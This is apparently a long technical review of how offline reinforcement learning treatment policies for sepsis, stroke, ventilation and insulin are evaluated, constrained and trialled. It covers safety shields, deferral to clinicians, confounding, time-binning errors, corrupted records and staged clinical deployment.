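The paper's theorem holds with probability at least 90% over the draw of the records. It guarantees that after any action the shield allows, some series of later actions would reach the target safely with probability at least 80%. The learned policy may not choose that series, because it picks the allowed action with the highest estimated return.

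The shield also doesn't count risks the policy has already taken, a limitation Galesloot and colleagues accept to keep the calculation manageable. Suppose the policy makes ten decisions for a patient, each between a harmless treatment and a more rewarding one with a 19% chance of immediate disaster. The shield allows the risky treatment every time, because its risk is below the 0.2 threshold and the harmless treatment remains available afterwards. A policy that always chose the risky treatment would cause a disaster in 88% of patients. With Pacman's threshold of 0.01, ten risks just under the limit would add up to almost 10%.

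A shield can instead keep track of how much risk remains. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attach an allowance $q$ to each state, starting from the total risk the user accepts. In the simplest case, an action is allowed only if the policy can assign allowances to the next states such that

$$\sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,q(s') \le q(s).$$

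The allowance of an unsafe state is 1, and no state's allowance can be lower than the smallest risk achievable from it. If the starting allowance is 0.2, one treatment with a 19% risk leaves about 0.012 for the rest of the stay, so the shield blocks a second such treatment. The proof that the total risk never exceeds the starting allowance requires known transition probabilities.

*RECREG* (2026) sets a separate risk limit for each decision and proves that the total risk stays within $\epsilon$ if the limits sum to at most $\epsilon$. For example, a total of 20% over ten decisions would allow 2% each. *ProSh* (2025) replaces the known model with a learned prediction of risk, so its guarantee depends on the prediction's accuracy. One could also combine an allowance with intervals estimated from records, but with few records the worst-case risks might use up the whole allowance at the first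 decision.

Galesloot and colleagues' theorem also assumes that every state has at least one action that passes. This assumption is likely to fail in intensive care if the unsafe state is death. In ICU-Sepsis, Alif and colleagues find that about one patient in eight dies even under the best policy limited to well-recorded treatments, and the risk for the sickest patients is presumably above 20% under any treatment. When no action passes, the method allows the actions closest to the threshold, and the guarantee no longer applies.

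### Staying close to a safe policy

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, limit a policy without modelling what happens after each action. They start from a safe policy $\pi_0$ whose average harm is within the user's tolerance $\alpha$, and from records of its actions and the resulting harm. The restricted version of a new policy $\pi$ is

$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a \mid x) \propto \min\big(\pi(a \mid x),\ \beta\,\pi_0(a \mid x)\big),$$

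where $x$ is the situation. The formula caps each action's probability at $\beta$ times its probability under the safe policy, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A small $\beta$ gives the safe policy back, and a large one gives the new policy.

To choose $\beta$, the method starts with a very small value and raises it in steps. At each step it reweights the safe policy's records to estimate the restricted policy's harm, and checks whether

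$$\sum_i \tilde w_i\,\ell_i + \tilde w_{\max}\,\ell_{\max} \le \alpha.$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the harm in record $i$, and the weights, including $\tilde w_{\max}$, add up to 1. The last term represents an imaginary extra case with the largest weight and the worst possible harm. The search stops at the first $\beta$ that fails and uses the one before it. Choosing the largest $\beta$ that passes, regardless of earlier failures, would favour values that by chance look less harmful in the data than they are.

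The software can run the restricted policy by rejection sampling, which draws actions from one policy and discards some of them. For a single decision in the dosing example, with the clinicians as the safe policy and $\beta = 2/3$, the software draws a dose with the clinicians' probabilities, so 20% of draws are high. It always accepts a high dose, accepts a standard dose with probability 3/8, and draws again after a rejection. It therefore chooses a high dose 40% of the time, as the formula requires. The software never has to compute the rescaling factor, which helps when there are too many possible actions to list, as with protein sequences. Rescaling makes the high dose twice as likely as under the clinicians even though $\beta$ is below 1, so $\beta$ itself is not an upper bound on the importance weight.

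Prinster and colleagues tested the method on tasks where a violation wastes effort but hurts nobody, with tolerances far higher than a hospital could accept. In one, a program chose which data points to learn from, and the method kept violations at the 20% target on three datasets. In another, a language model proposed sequences for an artificial problem that resembles protein design. Without a limit, more than 80% of its proposals were soon infeasible. Tolerances above 60% slightly improved the best result, probably because the search wasted fewer evaluations. In a third task, a standard optimiser exceeded a 40% limit at all three settings tried, while the restricted version stayed below it with similar or better rewards.

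The guarantee limits expected risk, averaged over both the cases and the draw of the calibration records, with some slack that depends on how much $\beta$ would change if a single record were replaced. If a hundred hospitals each calibrated a policy to a tolerance of 10%, half of them could end up with 5% harm and half with 15%. With a Seldonian test at $\delta = 0.05$, at most five would be expected to exceed the limit. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge this difference, but argue that limits on expected risk are less conservative and that their method can make an unsafe policy usable where a Seldonian test could only reject it.

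The method is also harder to apply to long treatments, because it assumes that the mix of situations stays the same, while a treatment policy changes the conditions its patients will be in later. Analysts could treat a whole stay as one action, but then the weights would be products of ratios again. In the two-dose example with 1,000 records, a largest weight of 16 would make the imaginary extra case add about 1.6 percentage points to the estimated harm, so the unrestricted candidate could never meet a 1% tolerance, even if none of the recorded patients had come to harm.

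### Deferring to a clinician

The policy can leave the decision to a clinician whenever the records contain too few uses of the proposed treatment in the patient's state, say fewer than 20. This simple rule checks coverage directly but doesn't account for when the clinician takes over. If the policy has already brought the patient into an unusual condition, the clinician may be too late to prevent harm.

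Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, treat deferral as one more action. At each step, they compare deferring now with following the policy for at least one more step, and in both cases they allow for deferrals later on. The policy defers if

$$\Pr\big(V_{\text{defer now}}(s) - c > V_{\text{continue}}(s)\big) > \tau,$$

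where $V$ is the expected return and $c$ is the cost of a clinician's time. To find the probability, they draw many models that are plausible given the records and count how often deferring comes out ahead. In tests on simulated and real data with changing conditions, this gave better outcomes for a given number of deferrals than earlier methods.

The threshold $\tau$ determines whether the system defers when coverage is poor. Suppose the policy looks better than the clinicians, but the records are so sparse that deferring is better in 30% of the plausible models. With $\tau = 0.1$ the system defers, but with $\tau = 0.5$ it follows the policy. A hospital that wants deferral to protect patients from gaps in the records therefore needs a low $\tau$ and must accept more deferrals.

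Deferral also affects how to interpret the results. *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* (2020) rewards a policy for leaving prescriptions to doctors, and compares it with doctors only on the patients for whom the policy decides. As the deferral rate rises above 40%, the gap between the policy and the doctors widens on both of the study's measures. But the policy is then deciding for fewer patients, so the overall benefit isn't necessarily larger. The fair comparison is between current practice and the combination of policy and doctors, across all patients.

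### Evaluating the policy together with its limits

For every limit in this section, off-policy evaluation has to estimate the value of the restricted policy, because that is the policy patients will encounter. The restriction can also make the estimate much more precise. Suppose the hospital in the two-dose example limits the probability of a high dose to 0.4 at each decision, down from the candidate's 0.8. The probability of two high doses falls from 0.64 to 0.16, and the largest weight falls from 16 to 4. The table uses the same simplified outcomes as before.

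| | Candidate | Candidate with the 0.4 limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest weight | 16 | 4 |
| Effective sample size of 1,000 records | 95 | 640 |
| Average number of high doses | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| True average outcome | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Empirical Bernstein lower bound from 1,000 records | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Records needed for that bound to exceed the clinicians' 0.54 | 4,400 | 2,800 |

The limit removes two-thirds of the expected improvement over the clinicians' 0.54, but the hospital can confirm the smaller improvement with fewer records. The difference in records needed grows with the length of treatment. After ten decisions, 1,000 records have an effective sample size of about 107 for the restricted policy, compared with less than one for the original. The restricted policy also meets the budget of one high dose per patient, which the original exceeded.

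Deferral has a similar effect. When the policy leaves a decision to clinicians, and they decide as they did in the records, that decision multiplies the weight by 1. If the candidate policy deferred the second decision whenever the first dose was high, the largest weight would again be 4.

Adding a limit after the evaluation can be dangerous even if the limit looks cautious. Suppose one high dose is harmful unless a second follows, and the average outcome is 0.7 after two high doses, 0.3 after one and 0.5 after none. The clinicians' average is 0.444 and the candidate's is 0.564, so the candidate passes the evaluation if there are enough records. The 0.4 limit lowers the candidate's average to 0.436, slightly worse than current practice, because nearly half the patients now get exactly one high dose.

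Analysts should use the probability of each action after all the limits have been applied, whether in the importance weights or in fitted Q-evaluation. Patients in the records who received a blocked treatment get a weight of zero. Any threshold, cap or deferral rule tuned on the records is part of the learned policy and needs the same held-out test.

Alif and colleagues show that restricting a policy to well-recorded treatments can remove the uncertainty caused by missing transitions. On ICU-Sepsis, they trained a standard offline learner called BCQ with and without this restriction. The restricted policy has a survival rate of 80.3% however one fills in the missing transitions. The unrestricted policy takes at least one poorly recorded action in 13% of stays, and its survival rate could be anywhere from 70.5% to 83.8%. But the benchmark can't be used to measure any harm the restriction would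 do to real patients, because under both of its rules for missing transitions, the best restricted policy is as good as the best policy overall, even if some rare treatment would save lives.

The value of 80.3% is also exact only for the benchmark, whose transition probabilities are estimates. Alif and colleagues built a similar benchmark from 2,000 hospital stays in a sepsis simulator with known dynamics. Five restricted methods had average values of 0.444 to 0.453 on this benchmark, compared with 0.440 for a sixth method. The true values were 0.364 to 0.422 for the five methods and 0.431 for the sixth. All 89 of the wins over the sixth method that were certified on the benchmark were therefore wrong.

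## Faults in the records that evaluation does not detect

The bounds and safety tests described so far assume that the records show which treatment each patient got, when they got it, and everything that influenced the choice. They also assume that future patients will resemble past ones. If any of these assumptions is false, a candidate policy can pass every test and still be worse than current practice. Testing the policy on held-out records doesn't reveal the problem, because those records have the same faults.

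### Reasons for treatment that nobody wrote down

Suppose half of the patients with a given set of readings are frail and half are robust. Clinicians can see at the bedside who is frail, but they don't record it in the chart. A high dose does nothing for robust patients and harms frail ones, so clinicians rarely give it to the frail.

| Patients | Share | Chance of a high dose | Survival with standard dose | Survival with high dose |
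| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robust | 50% | 35% | 70% | 70% |
| Frail | 50% | 5% | 40% | 30% |

In the records, seven in eight patients who got the high dose are robust. The survival rate is 65% among patients who got the high dose and 52% among the others, so the high dose looks 13 points better although it never helps anyone. A candidate policy that gives it to 80% of patients has an estimated survival rate of 62%, compared with 55% for the clinicians, but its true rate would be 51%.

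The usual diagnostics show no problem. Both doses are well covered, the importance weights average 1, and 2,000 records have an effective sample size of about 615. A t-test on these records would typically give a lower bound of 58%, so the candidate would pass. Importance sampling, fitted Q-evaluation and the doubly robust method would all give similar estimates, because they compare the same two groups of patients.

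This is confounding, and *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* says that assuming its absence is rarely justified. It gives the example of a clinician's overall impression of a patient, which can guide treatment without being recorded. Cautious learning methods don't solve the problem. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* acknowledges that conservative Q-learning reduces overestimates for poorly supported treatments but can't remove the bias caused by how clinicians selected patients. In the example above, one patient in five got the high dose, so a penalty on rare treatments would hardly affect that dose.

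Hidden information can also make clinicians look worse than they are. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) points out that analysts often model clinicians as picking treatments at random, with the frequencies seen in each state. Clinicians who have information the program lacks will probably do better than this model. In the example, 54% of patients would survive if a random 20% received the high dose, slightly fewer than when the clinicians choose who receives it. The fairer comparison is with their patients' actual outcomes.

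### How strong the hidden cause would have to be

Since the records can't show whether a hidden cause exists, sensitivity analysis asks how strong one would have to be to overturn the result. For a hidden factor $u$, one can assume that it changes the odds of a treatment by at most a factor $\Gamma$ in either direction:

$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \le \frac{\pi_b(a \mid s,u)\,/\,(1-\pi_b(a \mid s,u))}{\pi_b(a \mid s)\,/\,(1-\pi_b(a \mid s))} \le \Gamma.$$

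With $\Gamma = 1$ there is no confounding. For a larger $\Gamma$, each importance weight can lie anywhere in a range, and the analyst searches those ranges for the weights that give the candidate the lowest estimate. In the example, the candidate's worst-case survival rate falls to the clinicians' 55% when $\Gamma$ is about 1.3. The actual hidden cause is stronger than that, since being robust roughly doubles the odds of a high dose and being frail cuts them to about a fifth.

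The hospital wouldn't know those numbers, but it can use recorded variables to judge what is plausible. If leaving blood pressure out of the state changes the estimated odds of a high dose by a factor of 2, an unrecorded variable could plausibly change them by a factor of 1.3, and the result is fragile. Results for long treatments are more vulnerable because the factors for each decision multiply. Over ten decisions, a factor of up to 1.3 at each one can change a weight by a factor of almost 14.

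A simpler measure, the E-value, applies to a risk ratio $RR$ above 1 (for a ratio below 1, one takes its inverse):

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}.$$

The E-value is the smallest risk ratio that a hidden cause would need to have with both the treatment and the outcome to explain the whole effect. An apparent doubling of survival has an E-value of 3.4. Because the E-value grows with the apparent effect, even an implausibly large estimate can look reassuringly robust. Yan and colleagues estimated a relative risk of 0.22 for their sepsis policy, which corresponds to an E-value of 8.6, but the E-value doesn't test the simulator used for that estimate.

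### A stroke policy whose gain disappeared

Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, gives the most detailed example of a promising estimate that did not hold up. Rhee works for JLK, a medical AI company, but the main finding is negative. The study uses a Korean registry of stroke patients at 20 hospitals, with 44,894 patients in the main analysis. A policy chooses among six combinations of blood thinners and statins, once in the acute phase and once at discharge. The reward depends mainly on the patient's disability three months later, on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

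Most of that outcome depends on how severe the stroke was. Rhee therefore trained a model to predict disability from 743 facts known before treatment, and subtracted the prediction from the outcome:

$$r = -\frac{\text{disability at three months} - \hat f(x_0)}{6}.$$

The prediction $\hat f(x_0)$ explained 70% of the variation in disability. The residual measures whether a patient did better or worse than expected. Some versions of the reward also included a penalty for getting worse in the first 72 hours, and Rhee could adjust this penalty for prognosis in the same way.

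| Reward | Estimated gain over doctors | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three-month outcome | +0.0069 | +0.0001 to +0.0140 |
| With a penalty for early deterioration | +0.0101 | +0.0058 to +0.0145 |
| With the penalty, prognosis removed from the three-month outcome only | −0.0065 | −0.0111 to −0.0019 |
| With the penalty, prognosis removed from both | +0.0025 | −0.0024 to +0.0075 |

The p-value is 0.0002 in the second row, which many readers would take as strong evidence, and 0.291 in the last row. A similar analysis with disability after one year went from +0.0133 to −0.0004.

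Rhee's explanation for the drop is that the raw reward includes the severity of the stroke, so the evaluation counts differences in severity as effects of treatment. This is plausible but incomplete. For a fixed policy, subtracting a prediction based only on the patient's starting condition can't change the true gain, because the prediction cancels when two policies are compared on the same patients. An accurate evaluation would therefore estimate the same gain with either reward. The drop suggests that the evaluation had not fully accounted for severity, perhaps because the policy's state had only 421 features, compared with the prediction model's 743. Part of the drop may also be because the adjusted reward leaves out separate terms for death and good recovery, and because Rhee appears to have trained a new policy for each reward.

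The gain was also tiny from the start. One point of disability equals 0.167 on the reward scale, so the gain of 0.0101 is about 0.06 of a point, and Rhee treats a full point as the smallest difference that matters to patients. The p-values are probably too small because they come from 15 training and evaluation runs that reuse the same patients.

Before the adjustment, the gain of +0.0101 had passed a sensitivity check with an E-value of 18.4. That E-value deserves less weight than it seems to, because Rhee calculated the risk ratio by dividing the gain by its standard error and exponentiating the result, which measures the precision of the estimate rather than the size of the effect. Treating all 15 runs as independent would have raised the E-value to 302 without changing the effect. A common conversion for continuous outcomes uses the effect's size relative to the spread between patients.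 It would give an E-value of roughly 1.2, meaning that a very weak hidden cause could explain the gain. Rhee describes the precision-based conversion as non-standard and argues that E-values miss confounding within the reward, but a conventional E-value would probably have cast doubt on the gain.

Other estimators were little help. The effective sample size was 0.21% of the records, or about 94 patients, even though each patient had only two decisions. A doubly robust estimate with capped weights differed from the fitted Q-evaluation estimate by 0.055, eight times the gain in the first row. Across about 450 training runs, the learners' own value predictions were 5 to 131 times larger than the fitted Q-evaluation estimates, so a study that relied on them could have reported a large improvement.

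Rhee then tried methods from outside reinforcement learning. One uses separate models to predict each patient's outcome with and without a statin. Adjusting for prognosis cut the estimated benefit of statins by 75%, to about 0.05 points of disability. Another treats differences in prescribing between hospitals as a natural experiment, but hospitals that prescribed more anticoagulants also differed in 10 of the 28 other respects Rhee checked. Rhee also analysed later strokes directly and found no significant reduction in ischaemic strokes from any of the treatments. Anticoagulants even appeared to increase recurrence of any kind in patients with an irregular heartbeat. Rhee attributes this to confounding, since the patients who got anticoagulants had more severe strokes. Only 527 patients were available for comparison.

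Adjusting for prognosis can also remove some real benefit. In tests with artificial treatment effects, it removed about a quarter of the effect, and Rhee's more cautious limit is 27%. With an adjusted outcome and no penalty for early deterioration, the estimated gain is +0.0033, and correcting for a 27% loss would raise it to only about +0.0045. Comparing estimates with and without the adjustment is still a useful check because it needs no new data. Analysts shouldn't rely on an estimated gain that changes greatly when they subtract baseline prognosis from the reward.

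### Learning to stop treatment

Some patients stop receiving drugs because they and their families have chosen comfort care. If the state doesn't include that choice, a policy learned from their records may also give less treatment to very ill patients who want every effort to save them. Ren and Liao (2026) argue in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* that fitted Q-evaluation can't detect this error.

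Their counterfactual audit changes a patient's readings and tests whether the recommendation moves in the direction that clinical guidelines require. Blood lactate, for example, rises as shock gets worse. One of the two models they audited lowered the vasopressor dose as lactate rose, contradicting the guidelines, while the other responded consistently. The audit requires no estimate of the policy's value, so it can reveal errors that a good average hides. However, it can find errors only in responses that somebody thought to test, and it can miss a dose that changes in the right direction but by the wrong amount.

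### When the dose seems to come before its cause

Researchers often group irregularly timed records into time bins because most learning methods expect regular steps. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare, 43 of which used data resampled in time. The sepsis policies of Yan and colleagues and the ventilator policies of Lee and colleagues both use four-hour steps.

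Suppose a nurse measures high blood sugar at 9:00 and raises the insulin rate at 9:14. If the records are grouped into four-hour bins, both events fall in the bin from 8:00 to 12:00. The average blood sugar for that bin includes readings taken after the increase, so using it as the state before the increase would make some of the insulin's effects look like reasons for giving it. The recommended solution is to use the previous bin, from 4:00 to 8:00, as the state. But then the nurse would appear to have raised the insulin in response to the earlier, normal readings, and the high reading at 9:00 would look like a result of the increase.

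Frost and colleagues counted these reversals in the records of 12,238 intensive care patients on insulin infusions. They paired each high blood sugar reading with the increase in insulin that followed it, and each low reading with the decrease that followed. One-hour bins reversed the apparent order in more than 70% of pairs, and wider bins reversed more. This is roughly as expected, because the typical delay after a high reading was 14 minutes, and two events 14 minutes apart fall in the same one-hour bin about 77% of the time and in the same four-hour bin about 94%. Averaging also hid many episodes of dangerously high or low blood sugar.

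Frost and colleagues tested whether this matters for treatment in a simulated trial with 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts the simulator in place of animal studies. To produce the records, a moderately good program chose insulin rates at random intervals of 10 minutes to two hours. The researchers then trained three algorithms on four versions of these records and ran the resulting policies on six patients who were not in the training data.

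| Version of the records | Results in the simulator | Accuracy of fitted Q-evaluation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original timing | Two of the three algorithms clearly beat the program that made the records | Good |
| A separate decision every 10 minutes | One algorithm did slightly better than that program, the others did not | Fairly good |
| Two-hour bins | No improvement | Far too optimistic |
| Four-hour bins | All three did worse than that program | Far too optimistic |

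With the original timing, the exception was plain imitation, which doesn't try to improve on the records. Policies trained on four-hour bins did up to 60% worse than those trained on the original timing, yet evaluation on the binned records predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the simulated patients got. The evaluator was trained on the same distorted sequence of events as the policy, so it scored the policy's mistakes as good decisions.

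In the second row, splitting a two-hour infusion into twelve decisions doesn't reverse any events, so the evaluation stayed fairly accurate. But the policy learned to choose doses as if it could correct them every 10 minutes, and some doses then ran for two hours. A hospital would probably notice this problem from the evaluation and keep the old practice, whereas with binned data the evaluation would support adopting the policy.

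The remedy is to keep the original times and make the discount depend on how long each decision lasted. If $\Delta t$ is the time until the next decision, the target in fitted Q-evaluation becomes

$$r + \gamma^{\Delta t}\, Q(s',\pi),$$

where $r$ now includes all the discounted reward collected in between. This is a small change to the software. The simulated trial may exaggerate its benefit, because the intervals there were random, while real clinicians check unstable patients more often. In addition, the simulated patients had only a few recorded variables, so there was little else to make up for what binning lost.

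Narrower bins partly solve the problem. Sun and Tang (2026), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on sepsis records. They found the best overall performance and stability with one or two hours, though the pattern varied with how they trained the policies. They had to judge the policies from records, so their comparison can't show which ones would help patients. The glucocorticoid study above used 24-hour steps and acknowledges that these can miss rapid deterioration.

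Two checks would reveal a timing fault before anyone uses the policy to treat patients. Analysts can count how often a reading and the treatment it prompted fall in the same bin, as Frost and colleagues did. They can also evaluate the policy on records with the original timing, even if they trained it on binned records. If the estimated gain shrinks, the binned estimate was probably misleading.

### Another hospital or a later year

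An evaluation can be correct for the hospital that supplied the records and wrong for another with a different mix of patients. Suppose a candidate policy improves the average outcome by 0.06 for mild cases and worsens it by 0.04 for severe ones. The overall average would rise by 0.03 at a hospital where 70% of patients are mild cases, but fall by 0.01 at one where 30% are. A larger sample from the first hospital would not reveal the loss at the second.

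If the hospitals differ only in their mix of recorded patient types, analysts can correct for it by multiplying each patient's importance weight by

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)},$$

the ratio of how common that type of patient is in the two places. This requires only a description of the new hospital's patients, not their outcomes. The correction fails if the same treatment has different effects in the two hospitals, for instance because one has fewer nurses to watch for side effects. The baseline can also differ. A policy that improves on average care at one hospital may be a step backwards where the clinicians are better.

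Differences between hospitals in a policy's estimated benefit can be artefacts. In the stroke registry, the policy seemed to offer larger gains at hospitals whose doctors agreed with it less often (correlation −0.50). Rhee found that the correlation almost disappeared after removing prognosis from the reward. A company that had used the first result to pick hospitals for its software would have based its choice on noise or confounding.

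Time can have the same effect as distance. Korean stroke guidelines changed in 2018, and a policy trained on earlier patients agreed with doctors on 65.4% of later decisions. Rhee takes this to confirm that practice had shifted, but the figure is hard to interpret alone because policies trained on the whole registry agreed with doctors on 62% to 72% of decisions. Comparing the same policy's agreement on earlier and later patients would have been more informative.

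Even at a single hospital, the records may leave out some of the patients the policy will treat. Rhee excluded about 4,900 of the 49,800 eligible stroke patients because they had no three-month outcome. Their strokes were more severe, with an average score of 6.8 compared with 4.0 for the others. An evaluation on the remaining patients can't show how the policy would do for the excluded patients.

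Random splits of the data hide differences between hospitals and changes over time, because the training and test sets contain the same hospitals and years. A better check is to train the policy on all hospitals but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each hospital. For changes over time, the test set should be the most recent records. Before adopting a policy from elsewhere, a hospital should also repeat the evaluation on its own records and compare the policy's estimated results with its own current results. These checks reveal past differences but can't be used to predict the next change in guidelines.

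### Missing and false entries

If a dose is missing from the chart, the software usually counts the patient as having received less treatment. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* warns that this shifts the estimated value of each treatment. The size of the shift depends on which patients' doses are missing.

Suppose 20% of patients get a high dose, and staff forget to record one high dose in five, mostly in emergencies. Patients whose high dose went unrecorded have an average outcome of 0.3, the other high-dose patients 0.7, and standard-dose patients 0.5. The true average after a high dose is 0.62, an advantage of 0.12. But the records count the patients with unrecorded doses as standard-dose patients, so the advantage appears to be 0.21. Comparing the charts with pharmacy stock records or infusion pump logs would reveal the missing doses.

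A few false entries can do more damage than many missing ones, because importance weights can give a single record a large influence on the estimate. In *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Ozisik and Thomas (2020) studied how safety tests perform when someone deliberately adds false records to make a bad policy pass. This is a worst case, so a test that withstands it also withstands the same number of accidental errors, such as a treatment entered under the wrong patient's name. They found that a single corrupted record can break the guarantee of several existing methods.

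When treatments are long, one false record could push an ordinary importance sampling estimate far above the highest possible outcome, which makes the error easy to notice. With weighted importance sampling, a false record with a very large weight can determine most of the estimate without making it implausible. Analysts can't simply delete unusual records, because a record of a rare but real event may look just like a false one.

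The defence is to cap the importance weights. The user states how many records might be corrupted and how much they could be allowed to raise the lower bound. The method sets the cap to keep the increase within that tolerance, and a candidate has to beat the baseline by the same margin. For the simplest bound, with 1,000 records and a tolerance of 0.05, protection against one corrupted record requires a cap of about 49. This cap wouldn't affect the two-dose example, where the largest weight is 16. Protection against ten corrupted records requires a cap of about 5, which would reduce the candidate's estimated outcome from 0.66 to 0.35. The candidate would then fail against the clinicians' 0.54, even though it is better. A hospital could realistically face this problem, since ten errors in 1,000 charts is not an extreme assumption.

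The cap limits the damage but doesn't show which records are false. To find them, analysts can check the original charts of the patients with the largest weights, about 40 out of 1,000 in the two-dose example. They can also recompute the bound without each of these patients in turn, and treat a pass that depends on one or two of them as a failure until someone has confirmed the entries. According to the NeurIPS meta-review of the paper (2020), a mathematical guarantee doesn't replace a field's safety requirements, and an algorithm for diabetes treatment would still need medical oversight.

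## Silent running, trials and monitoring after release

Even a policy that has passed every test on past records has not yet been used to treat patients. Before routine use, a hospital can gather evidence in stages that gradually expose patients to the policy.

| Stage | Who chooses the treatment | What it can show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulator | The policy, for simulated patients | How the policy behaves over a whole treatment, if the simulator is accurate |
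| Silent running | Clinicians, who don't see the advice | Whether the data arrive in time, and how often the advice is missing or extreme |
| Advice | Clinicians, who see the advice | How the advice changes their decisions |
| Randomised trial | Clinicians, with the advice in one group and without it in the other | Whether patients do better on average |
| Monitored release | Clinicians with the advice, or the policy within its limits | Rarer harms and changes over time |

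### Before anyone follows the advice

A simulator gives independent evidence only if it differs from the one used in training. Yan and colleagues trained and tested their sepsis policy in simulators of the same kind. Yu and colleagues trained their ventilator policy on patient records and then ran it on 98 digital twins, where it did better than existing offline learning methods. Because a twin responds to whatever settings the policy chooses, this test includes conditions caused by the policy's own earlier decisions. But a twin that reproduces a patient's past readings may respond wrongly to settings the patient never had.

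Silent running, also called shadow mode, uses live data, so it can reveal that a policy needs information that isn't available in time. *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a review of reinforcement learning in healthcare, describes a study of whether the AI Clinician, a sepsis policy developed for intensive care, could work in emergency departments. Fewer than 1% of patients had complete data by the sixth hour, and 49% received no treatment.

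A silent run also produces new records that weren't used in training, so analysts can repeat the off-policy evaluation on them. The run can't show whether the advice helps, because nobody follows it. It also tests the policy only on patients as the clinicians' treatment has left them. In the two-dose example, four in five of the silent recommendations for the second dose would be for patients whose first dose was standard, compared with one in five if the candidate policy had chosen the first dose.

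### The AI Clinician since 2018

The AI Clinician recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors. Its developers at Imperial College London trained it on data from 17,083 intensive care patients in Boston, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. They split each stay into four-hour blocks and assigned each block to one of 750 states.

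Imperial College London's announcement of the 2018 results, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, reported that the system matched or beat the doctors' decision 98% of the time in an analysis of 96,000 patient records. The 98% can only be a comparison of estimated values. The announcement also said that mortality was lowest where the doctors' doses agreed with the system's. Imperial BRC (2018), the biomedical research centre that supported the work, named a trial in UK hospitals as the next step.

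Criticism followed within months. Frost and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Jeter and colleagues that questioned whether the system had learned optimal treatment and pointed out that four-hour averages can hide extreme readings. They also cite several later studies in which changing the length of the time step changed both the learned sepsis policy and its estimated value, which makes such estimates weak support for changing a patient's treatment.

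The AI Clinician's developers have since assessed its safety. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four clinical hazards in sepsis resuscitation for this assessment. Such an assessment can find dangerous recommendations without estimating survival, but it covers only the hazards on the list.

The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a plan to run the AI Clinician in shadow mode in two NHS trusts and compare its recommendations with doctors' decisions. A second stage would show the advice to clinicians. MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2*, a copy of a trial registration, says that the XP1 investigators showed batches of patient data to off-duty intensive care clinicians, which let the investigators check the algorithm on current UK patients.

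XP2 would put the system at the bedside in four intensive care units, with a target of 64 participants. Doctors would see each suggested dose and record whether it seemed too high, too low or appropriate, whether it would change their prescription, and whether they would step in if a machine were about to give that dose automatically. The last question is useful because it separates advice a doctor merely wouldn't have chosen from advice she considers dangerous.

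The main outcomes of XP2 are technical, such as how often the system fails to respond. The study has no comparison group and was designed to prepare for a large randomised trial. MedPath's copy lists it as not yet recruiting. A second copy, also titled *AI Clinician XP2*, gives its status as unknown and its last update as February 2023. Neither copy reports results, and none of the three prospective trials that Frost and colleagues found in their 2026 review involved the AI Clinician. The public case that the AI Clinician would save lives therefore still rests mainly on the 2018 estimates.

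### When care happens to resemble the advice

The evidence for VentPilot, a system published in October 2026 that recommends ventilator settings, has a similar gap. Its developers built it using the records of 3,002 adults, validated it on those of 283 from Seoul National University Hospital and checked it externally on those of 1,011 from the Mayo Clinic. Patients whose care more closely resembled the system's recommendations had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in the Seoul group and 3.1 more in the Mayo group.

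These figures are associations, as Azra Bihorac, a researcher in the field, explains in Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot's ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026). Nobody assigned patients to care guided by VentPilot. Doctors treated them as usual, and researchers later measured how closely the treatment matched VentPilot's recommendations. The two may match more often when a patient is easier to manage.

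A calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose half of the patients are stable and have 20 ventilator-free days on average, the other half are unstable and have 10, and the settings make no difference to either group. If care resembles the advice for 80% of stable patients but only 40% of unstable ones, the patients with matching care will average 16.7 days and the others 12.5, a gap of about four days even though the system has no effect. VentPilot's developers weighted the comparison to adjust for measured differences between patients, which would remove this gap only if the records showed who was stable.

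The developers also ran fitted Q-evaluation, which estimated a higher value for VentPilot than for the clinicians. That estimate is in units of the system's reward, so it doesn't confirm the figure of 5.0 ventilator-free days. The AI Clinician's finding about mortality and matching doses has the same weakness as the ventilator-free-days result.

### What clinicians do with advice

Once clinicians see the advice, patients get neither the learned policy nor the old practice. If clinicians follow the advice with probability $f$ and otherwise decide as before, the policy in use is

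$$\pi_{\text{used}}(a \mid s) = f\,\pi(a \mid s) + (1-f)\,\pi_b(a \mid s).$$

In the two-dose example with $f = 0.5$, each patient has a 50% chance of a high dose at each decision. The average outcome is 0.60, halfway between the clinicians' 0.54 and the candidate's 0.66. In practice $f$ varies from patient to patient, and the result depends on whether doctors reject bad advice or good advice.

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, which tested responses to safe and unsafe advice in a physical simulation, points out that a system meant to improve on current care has to recommend things that doctors wouldn't ordinarily do. Doctors therefore can't simply reject whatever looks unusual. They have to separate advice that is new and better from advice that is harmful, often without an explanation.

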